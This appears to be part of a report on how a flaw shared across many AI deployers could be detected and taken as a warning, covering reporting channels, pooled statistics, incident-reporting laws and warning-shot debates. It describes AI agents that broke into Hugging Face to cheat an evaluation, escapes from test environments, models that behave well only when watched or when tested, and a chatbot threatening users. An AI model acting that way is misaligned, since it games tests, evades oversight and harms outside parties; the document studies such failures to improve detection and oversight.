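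Two of the missing details, version and route, would let readers match a report to others of the same flaw. If thirty people write that "Claude Sonnet 4" has become careless, nobody can tell whether they were on the same snapshot, or whether they used Anthropic's own service or Amazon Bedrock. The routing fault of August 2025 affected those two services very differently. Cattell and colleagues add that users of an online service usually cannot see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce the fault once the provider changes the version.

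There is also no obvious place to report many flaws. Of the developers' four channels in the survey, three are for security vulnerabilities and one is for content that breaks OpenAI's policies. A summary that drops a "not" fits neither category, so the clerk would presumably write to customer support. Some of the public databases accept any kind of incident involving any system, but Wei and Heim say that such databases lack support from industry and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Many AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that Anthropic's and OpenAI's channels existed.

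FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory, and shows only those that fit the case. Reporters can send the same machine-readable report to several recipients, chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. An optional session identifier could help the provider find the original exchange in its logs. FLARE-AI can also replace a reporter's identity with a one-way hash, a scrambled code that nobody can turn back into a name. If the code stays the same from one report to the next, a recipient could tell whether eight complaints came from one company or eight, without knowing who any of them are.

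By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the reports people send. This protects reporters, but it means FLARE-AI can't count the reports, so someone else has to receive enough of them to see a pattern. FLARE-AI's effect on how much people report is still unknown. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who were filing real flaws and are keener to report than most deployers.

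### Who holds enough records to combine them

A provider that can look at the traffic need not wait for reports. How much it can see depends on how deployers reach the model. OpenAI states that it creates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use by default. These may contain prompts, answers and information derived from them, such as automatic classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days unless the law or another listed reason requires longer. According to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can choose zero data retention for the API, which keeps their content out of those logs.

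| Route to the model | What the provider can see | Who else could pool |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API, with OpenAI's default terms | Prompts, answers and classifier verdicts, for up to 30 days | Nobody outside the provider |
| The same API with zero data retention | Requests as they pass through, but no log of eligible content afterwards | Each deployer, for its own traffic |
| Cloud reseller | Whatever the reseller's terms allow, perhaps only totals | The reseller |
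| Downloadable weights | Nothing | Hosting companies, or each user who runs the model |

The purpose of the logs matters as much as their contents, because a provider may hold everything it needs to find a flaw without anyone having permission to look. OpenAI says it needs the logs to enforce its usage policies and reduce harmful use, which is a different purpose from checking whether lease summaries are accurate. Privacy controls limited Anthropic engineers' access to the affected conversations when they investigated the faults of August 2025.

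Thirty days of stored text is long enough to detect some flaws. The thousand deployers in the example based on Anthropic's routing fault would have needed about two weeks of pooled reviews to detect it at its early level. But thirty days is too short for comparing two snapshots when customers switch in different months, or for finding out in November whether a newly noticed habit was already present in August. A provider could get round this by keeping counts after it deletes the text. In principle this would work even with zero data retention, if the provider checked each answer as it went out and stored only a running total. But it would have to choose beforehand what to count, because it could not search deleted text for a habit noticed later.

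Resellers are harder to classify because their terms differ. When Anthropic described its August faults, it gave the share of Claude requests that went to the wrong servers on Bedrock and on Google's Vertex AI, so the provider evidently receives totals in some cases. When people run downloadable weights on their own machines, as many did with DeepSeek's R1, the provider relies entirely on what they choose to tell it.

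Access to pooled records from its own app let OpenAI publish estimates in October 2025 of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that in any week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of planning or intending suicide. With 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures describe users, but the model would be flawed if it answered such people badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that an update, made after work with more than 170 mental-health experts, cut the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%.

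No outside deployer could have produced these estimates. At the same rate, a company that runs a wellbeing app for 5,000 people a week would see three or four users with signs of psychosis or mania. If the rate rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, the company would need about 166,000 users to detect the rise, by the earlier sample-size formula. That is 33 weeks of the app's traffic, even if each week's users were all new. OpenAI has 800 million users a week, and it also has a base rate, which an isolated deployer lacks.

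The accuracy of such estimates depends heavily on the method of detection. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would wrongly flag more people than the entire 0.07%. A provider looking for a rare flaw in its logs has the same problem. Providers usually handle it by having people read a sample of the flagged conversations, which again raises the question of who may read them.

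Longpre and colleagues suggest that competition also discourages developers from sharing reports. An outsider could combine the reports instead, and American aviation offers a precedent. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines but has NASA, which does not, run its voluntary reporting system. Wei and Heim call this arrangement the gold standard for voluntary reporting. NASA can guarantee reporters anonymity and offers them some legal protection, so pilots and others can describe their own mistakes.

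Wei and Heim also compare AI with farm pesticides, where the harm is scattered and no single body sees all of it. American agencies combine information from farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and state governments. AI deployers, resellers and providers are more like these scattered sources than like airlines, and Wei and Heim suggest several reporting systems for different groups. But if several collectors each get only some of the reports, they need a common label to match them.

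### Counting the way drug regulators do

For decades, drug regulators have worked with incomplete, unverified reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Most side effects are never reported, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without trouble, so analysts cannot use them to calculate how often a drug causes a rash. Instead, they check whether rashes make up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug.

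To see how the method would apply to AI models, suppose a public database has 1,000 complaints about one model, 40 of which say that a summary left out a word such as "not". It also has 20,000 complaints about other models, 200 of which describe the same fault.

| | Lost a negative | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| The suspected model | 40 | 960 |
| All other models | 200 | 19,800 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the two rows:

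(40 / 960) / (200 / 19,800) ≈ 4.1

The odds that a complaint concerns a lost negative are about four times as high for this model as for the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 5.8. Analysts commonly treat a ratio as a signal worth investigating when the lower end of its interval is above 1, and here it is well above 1.

The main advantage is that general under-reporting cancels out. If users report only one failure in twenty, for every kind of failure and every model, all four numbers shrink in proportion and the ratio stays the same. The method also doesn't require knowing how much traffic each model handles, which providers seldom reveal. Nor do reporters have to be sure of the cause, since a clerk who doesn't know whether the model is to blame can still file one of the 40 complaints.

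Unequal reporting does not cancel out of the ratio. If a popular post about lost negatives made users of the suspected model three times as likely to report them, the ratio would triple without any change in the model. Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If an outage brought in another 1,000 complaints about slow answers, the 40 would be out of 2,000, and the ratio would fall to 2.0.

The records also have to name the snapshot. Suppose four snapshots are sold under the same name, one of them loses negatives, and users have sent 1,000 complaints about each. The flawed snapshot has 40 complaints about lost negatives and the others have 10 each, so records that give only the model's name show 70 out of 4,000. The ratio falls from 4.1 to 1.8. An analyst would probably still notice a ratio of 1.8, but with fewer reports or more snapshots the signal would disappear.

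Inconsistent vocabulary is a smaller obstacle. Drug regulators use a standard list of medical terms, but the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed classify flaws in incompatible ways. If reporters split the lost negatives evenly among four labels for every model, an analyst who looked at one label would find 10 in 1,000 compared with 50 in 20,000. The ratio would still be about 4.0, but its uncertainty range would widen to between 2.0 and 8.0.

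The comparison group causes the most trouble. The ratio shows only whether one model differs from the rest, so it can't reveal a flaw that all the models share. If 800 of the 20,000 other complaints described lost negatives instead of 200, both rows would have 4% and the ratio would be 1. If half of the comparison complaints came from models that share the flaw, the ratio would be 1.6. Drug analysts have the same problem when they compare a medicine only with close chemical relatives that cause the same side effect, and they can widen the comparison to unrelated drugs.

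Drug-safety analysts can compare a drug with unrelated drugs, but there may be no unrelated AI models to compare with. Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, and successive snapshots from one company inherit faults from earlier ones. An analyst could compare against older models, or against complaints about human-written summaries, though a database of AI complaints would not contain those. She could also compare kinds of work. If complaints about lost negatives were common for leases and rare for recipes across all the models, it would be worth testing whether something about long legal sentences causes the error, whichever models were at fault.

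A high ratio is only a reason to investigate. Law firms may prefer the suspected model, in which case its users read more sentences where a "not" matters. To check, someone would have to give the same leases to several models and count the errors.

### Matching cases of food poisoning

If contaminated spinach goes to shops in twenty states, each state may have only two or three patients, and each doctor sees what looks like an ordinary stomach infection. Like the property firm's clerk, the doctor has no reason to suspect a shared cause. In 1996, three years after hamburgers from a restaurant chain made hundreds of people ill in the western United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up PulseNet, a network of public-health laboratories that compares bacteria from patients across the country.

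When a laboratory finds bacteria such as Salmonella in a patient's sample, a public-health laboratory sequences the bacteria's DNA and adds the result to a shared database. Until 2019, most laboratories used a cruder pattern of DNA fragments instead. Software searches the database for groups of recent cases whose bacteria are nearly identical. Unrelated infections usually come from bacteria that differ measurably, so a close match between patients in Ohio and Oregon suggests that they ate something from the same source. Investigators then ask the patients what they ate, and can check whether bacteria found in a food or a factory match those from the patients.

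If deployers won't report a flaw until they are sure of it, and can't be sure until others report, nobody reports. PulseNet avoids this problem because laboratories send in bacterial sequences from ill patients without needing a doctor to suspect an outbreak, weigh the downsides of reporting or wonder whether somebody else will do it.

Software can easily store the snapshot's name with each answer, but matching snapshot names are weaker evidence of a common cause than matching bacterial fingerprints. A bacterial strain is rare among people who are well, so two patients with the same strain probably share a source. A popular snapshot produces millions of good answers as well as the bad ones, so two failures from the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 might have nothing else in common.

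Like a record of what a patient ate, the identifier becomes evidence when an analyst knows how common it is among everybody else. Suppose someone collected the week's sixty summaries with a lost "not", from sixty property firms, and 48 of them came from one snapshot. If that snapshot handles 20% of such firms' summaries, the analyst would expect about 12, and chance would almost never produce 48. If it handles 80%, 48 is what she would expect from a fault in all the models, or in the way firms scan their leases. She therefore needs the shares of traffic, which only providers, resellers and large software suppliers can give her.

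The route and the date would help for the same reason. For example, the stray Thai characters of August 2025 appeared only on Anthropic's own service.

The failure itself is the closest thing to a true fingerprint. If a particular text always triggers a flaw, two deployers can exchange that text and test it on the same snapshot. If both get the same bad answer, the match is as good as PulseNet's. A flaw that occurs at random has no such text, so the analyst has to group failures by their descriptions. That is harder, because grouping software may split failures that belong together, as it perhaps did in Li and colleagues' study of coding agents.

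PulseNet's routine may be the more useful thing to copy. A deployer's software could send a short record every time an employee corrects an AI answer, whatever the reason. The record would include the snapshot, the route, the date, the type of task and the type of error, but not the lease or the client's name. Most corrections would reflect ordinary mistakes or the deployer's own faults, and these would give the pool its base rate. Staff would have nothing to decide, so the volunteer's dilemma would arise only once, when the company chose whether to join.

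Companies might still refuse, because careful firms that correct many answers would look worse than careless ones, and a deployer might worry that the record could be used against it in court. PulseNet also misses the many people who recover at home without seeing a doctor. Reports from deployers would similarly miss errors in summaries that nobody compared with the lease.

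## Whether a spreading flaw would be taken as a warning of worse to come

Suppose someone pools the lease summaries, finds the lost negatives and persuades the provider to fix the model. The provider could treat the flaw as one more bug, or it could conclude that thousands of firms rely on a model it cannot fully check and that the next shared flaw might do far more harm. Writers on AI safety use "warning shot" to mean an AI failure serious and clear enough to change what developers or governments do before a catastrophe. They mostly mean failures in which systems escape human control, but much of their argument also applies to more ordinary flaws.

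### Five conditions for a warning

A failure must meet five conditions to change decisions in time. Somebody must notice it. Somebody must attribute it to the model, because a hospital that blames its own software will change only that software. It must be serious enough to get the attention of executives and officials, who have many other problems. It must have a clear date, because newspapers and legislatures respond more readily to events than to a slow rise in a rate. And it must come early enough for people to act before something worse happens.

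How early a warning must come depends on who has to act on it. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took almost nine months to go from proposal to statute, according to the dates in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists its effective date as 1 January 2027. A warning six months before a catastrophe could therefore be early enough for a provider but too late for a legislature that had no bill yet.

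If each of the five conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, a failure would meet all of them about 17% of the time. Real failures vary more than this. A severe one is easier to notice and date, so it may meet most of the conditions, while a small one may meet hardly any.

### Doubts that anyone would heed one

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. If each of the three had behaved like a lone student, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups. Everyone in these groups was a real subject, unlike in the seizure experiment, so the result is better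 evidence that a whole group can fail to act, though there were only eight groups.

Yudkowsky thinks the students worried more about looking foolish than about whether there was a fire. Each tried to seem calm and saw two other calm people. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Readers of the essay replied that people obey alarms because schools drill them to, and that alarms exist for frequent, familiar dangers.

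Like the students, each deployer of a flawed model sees others carrying on as usual. A provider's public notice can work as the alarm. When Anthropic described faults in Claude on its status page in September 2025, a customer who had half suspected a problem with the model could say so without seeming careless.

The writer Gwern doubts that people would recognise a warning shot. In a comment quoted under Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." By definition little harm has happened, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug. Gwern's example is Sydney, the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in 2023. Many people found its threats to users funny because it could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and people got used to it.

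Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an event warns only people who already have a view of what it would mean. She had studied what linguists thought a machine would need in order to talk like a person. When she saw ChatGPT do it, she left her job and started the group within months, while many people who saw the same thing carried on as before. She concludes that a disaster will win support in proportion to the work campaigners have done beforehand. One person's reaction proves little, but her view explains why the same failure can alarm an engineer and amuse other people.

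The best-known historical argument comes from Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. He had told colleagues to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. COVID-19 had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He thought a ban should have been much easier to achieve than restraining AI, because only a few researchers wanted the work to continue, while huge economic forces support AI.

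COVID-19 is a poor test of whether governments heed a clear warning about laboratories, however, because nobody has established that the virus came from one. It therefore did not meet the attribution condition for the policy that Soares cared about. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that halted funding for some of this research, but only funding from the American government.

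One reply to Soares lists cases in which governments did respond strongly, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that threatened failures at the start of 2000. Its author thinks the factors that matter include how concentrated the harm is in time, whether it could affect the decision-makers personally, and whether they have a response ready. These cases fit the five conditions fairly well. The timing of the 2001 attacks was known to the minute, and investigators soon knew who was responsible. No disaster preceded the Y2K response, but the problem had a known cause and an exact deadline.

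Even developers who heed a warning may not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between developers in which the winner takes almost everything. A disaster harms a developer about equally whoever causes it, so expecting a worse disaster doesn't change the advantage of being first. The paper predicts that a warning shot could speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival wins has more reason to win the worse it expects a disaster to be. According to the paper, a warning would slow the race if it led governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause. The conclusion depends heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption, which fits a race to build a uniquely powerful system better than it fits companies selling similar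 models to the same banks.

### Reasons to expect one anyway

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that partial and ambiguous warnings are now more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed when they pictured AI going from apparently safe to uncontrollable with little in between. One reason is that developers replace models often, so a model that expects replacement might make a clumsy attempt at its goal before it is capable of succeeding. Models are also very good at some things and bad at others, so one could overestimate its abilities and fail in public. And progress may be slow enough to leave time for several such failures.

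Because people might not respond well, the essay recommends deciding in advance what to do. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger." With commitments of this kind, a warning can trigger action, but people could still disagree about whether a particular failure is evidence of "imminent" and "concrete" danger.

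One commenter on Elmore's post thinks the political argument misses the main benefit of accidents. Air-crash investigators need the details of a crash so that engineers can reproduce the failure and prevent it, not to persuade anyone that flying should be safe. On this view, a shared flaw that never reaches the news could still be valuable if its discoverers kept the records. Deployers who fix the problem with a new prompt and delete the old outputs lose that benefit as well.

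Elmore and the more hopeful writers agree that someone has to explain what an event means. They disagree about how likely it is that anyone will have prepared enough to do so when an event comes. The kind of flaw matters at least as much as the preparation, because some flaws give even prepared people very little to work with.

### Four kinds of flaw

| Kind of flaw | Noticed | Attributed to the model | Serious | Datable | Early enough |
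|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous and mild | Within days | Usually | No | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical | Late | In retrospect | Only in total | Rarely | Seldom |
| Triggered everywhere at once | Immediately | Probably soon | Can be | To the minute | Not for that event |
| Shown only when apparently unobserved | One slip at a time | With difficulty | Slips look minor | Each slip separately | Possibly |

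An obvious but mild flaw, such as GPT-4o's flattery, meets every condition for being taken as a warning except seriousness. The provider can fix it in days, so most people remember it as a brief embarrassment. The provider may add a useful test for that behaviour, but the quick fix also encourages people to assume that quick fixes will always be available.

A statistical flaw can do enormous harm and still look like a series of small complaints. Elmore imagines an AI that controls intensive-care equipment and causes several thousand deaths. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, and much of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the real cause. The AI in her story acts deliberately, but an ordinary error would be even harder to recognise.

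As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 hospitals use the same model, each with 500 intensive-care deaths a year, and that a flaw raises deaths by 1%, or five a year per hospital. Chance alone moves a hospital's yearly total by about 22 in either direction, so a single hospital would need about 380 years to detect the rise, with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate and 90% power as before. All the hospitals together would need about 140 days, by which time the flaw would have killed about 1,900 people. In practice, a bad flu season could easily shift the total by more than 1%, so analysts would also need a comparison with hospitals that don't use the model. The eventual finding would be strong evidence, but it would be a difference between two death rates over several months, not a disaster on a particular day.

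Having more deployers gives no earlier warning of a flaw that is triggered everywhere at once. The trigger could be a date, or a phrase in a news story that thousands of products read on the same morning. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) recalls that in 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million computers and grounded airlines. Nobody had an earlier, smaller failure to learn from.

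How widely the triggers are spread over time matters more than the number of deployers. If a flaw strikes each of 1,000 deployers at a random time within a month, the first failure comes after about 43 minutes on average. A provider that recognised it immediately and took two days to fix it could prevent over 90% of the failures. With ten deployers, the first failure would come after less than three days, so having a thousand helps only a little. If all the triggers fall within one hour, the first of the thousand failures comes after about four seconds, and nobody can act in time. Staggered upgrades would help, because a flaw in a new snapshot could not strike deployers who had not yet switched. People who survived such an event could still take it as a warning about the next one.

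A model that misbehaves only when it seems unobserved comes closest to what most writers on warning shots fear. Thousands of deployers give it many chances to misjudge whether anyone is looking. If it misjudges once in ten million interactions, a thousand deployers that together handle ten million interactions a day will catch it about once a day. If they report 5% of cases, the provider hears of one every 20 days, each from a different company and about a different odd action. Each company can blame its case on a bad prompt or a confused agent.

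Repeating the request makes these cases harder to believe. An engineer who asked for a summary of the same lease often enough would eventually see a "not" disappear again, but a model that recognises tests will behave well however many times she tries. The best evidence is then any records kept of what the model did in ordinary use, since it can't change its past behaviour.

A discussion titled *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* holds that a convincing case would show both impressive technical ability and clear misalignment, meaning the AI was plainly pursuing something its developers had not intended. An AI caught subverting security measures to escape could qualify, but one that occasionally writes insecure code would be too weak an example. By that standard, the worse code DeepSeek-R1 wrote for users in Tibet was a weak warning, even though it could have done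 real damage.

### What companies would have to report

Laws could make companies report failures that nobody would otherwise treat as warnings, but the laws mostly cover incidents. Wei and Heim distinguish a flaw, a condition of the system, from an incident, an event that harmed someone or nearly did. A company may therefore know of a flaw for months without having an incident to report.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that market "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These companies often deploy somebody else's model. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company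 must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The duty to report therefore depends partly on attribution, which is the hardest step for isolated deployers.

This duty was due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced draft definitions and examples to help companies prepare. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 will probably have little effect before then, and a lease summariser would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

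California's SB 53 puts the duty on the developers of the largest models. Under AGORA's text of the law as enacted, a "critical safety incident" can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
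- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a "single incident". The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

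The 5,000 extra hospital deaths a year would probably not qualify, because they would be thousands of separate events and the list of conduct does not include wrong treatment recommendations. In the EU a single death could count, although companies report deaths linked to medical devices mainly under separate rules. The sixty leases a week with a missing "not" would fall outside both laws.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions as California (New York State Assembly, 2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has happened, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The lower standard of proof should speed up reports of recognised disasters, but not of scattered failures that nobody has yet connected.

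Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested their own reporting criteria on ten documented cases. Unlike the EU and Californian laws as they stood in April 2026, the criteria allow assessors to group small incidents that share a cause. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might have counted as moderately severe, and only the whole group reached the threshold for international action. The researchers rated the cases using their own judgement, so the results are better evidence of how such a rule would work than of how often it would succeed.

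The idea comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which makes financial companies add together related technical incidents with the same root cause. A similar rule for AI would remove the "single incident" obstacle, but a company can group incidents by root cause only after it has found the cause. Until then, each of the sixty property firms would still have just one bad summary.

Another proposal from Gomez and colleagues avoids this difficulty. Banks accept some losses from fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance, whatever the cause. Providers could similarly count agreed types of harm and report when the rate rose abnormally. Regulators would need common categories and several years of data to set the tolerances, and a flaw present since a model's release would already be part of the normal rate.

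### OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026

The incident that people have most readily called a warning shot came from a developer's own testing, not from a deployer's product. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation.

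Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. KQED describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and quotes Hugging Face as saying that this matched an attack the industry had been forecasting. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model, as Simon Willison (2026) notes in his summary of the published documents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It said so publicly the next day.

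Recognition therefore took nine days from the start of the attack and four from Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face had the evidence of harm, while OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done, and the disclosure gave OpenAI a date and a target to look for. Deployers played no part. One of the models involved had not been released, so no outside company could have seen that model's behaviour beforehand.

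OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and OpenAI did not learn of it until August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also says that the company's agents ran a breakout lasting months before the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare delay occurred even though an intrusion into a national health system sounds serious enough to attract attention by itself. Even a severe event can take a long time to recognise if the people who hold the two parts of the evidence are not in contact.

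The Hugging Face attack changed what people said and some of what they did. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September three state lawmakers, from California, New York and Illinois, called it "a warning shot to us all" and asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because of the attack and had asked California to strengthen SB 53. These are real responses, but a company's own rules and a voluntary pact are easier to abandon than a law.

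Existing laws did not clearly class the attack as a warning that had to be reported. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official in California's emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and there were no reports of a billion dollars in damage, so the only remaining ground for a report was the clause about deceiving the developer. That clause exempts behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is designed to elicit an attack on another company. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the attack would trigger the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The public learned of the attack because the two companies chose to disclose it.

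### Whether one severe event warns better

The Hugging Face incident supports the view that a single severe event may be a clearer warning than a widespread mild flaw, because it had a victim, a date and, within days, a known culprit. Mogull adds another reason. Customers of a cloud service choose it and sign a contract that allows for downtime, but Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI about the risks of OpenAI's tests. Mogull compares the incident to a chemical leak that drifts over a town, and thinks more incidents of this type would make regulation more likely. Deployers of a flawed model are customers, so the provider can offer them a refund. The tenant with the wrong lease summary never chose the model, but probably does not know one was involved.

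A single event is easy to blame on its circumstances. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, one possible lesson was to build better test environments. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, which made it harder to see the problem as OpenAI's alone. But Meta's case involved a misconfiguration at an outside testing company, so even after three cases people could still blame the set-up more than the models.

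Having many deployers helps a great deal when a flaw is rare but unmistakable. Suppose a model does something obviously terrible once in ten billion interactions. A single deployer with 10,000 interactions a day would wait about 2,700 years on average to see it. A thousand such deployers would see it after about 1,000 days on average, and if the provider took a month to respond to the first case, the chance of a second in that month would be only 3%. This works only if the failures are independent, so that they don't all happen at once, and if the first one is small enough to recover from.
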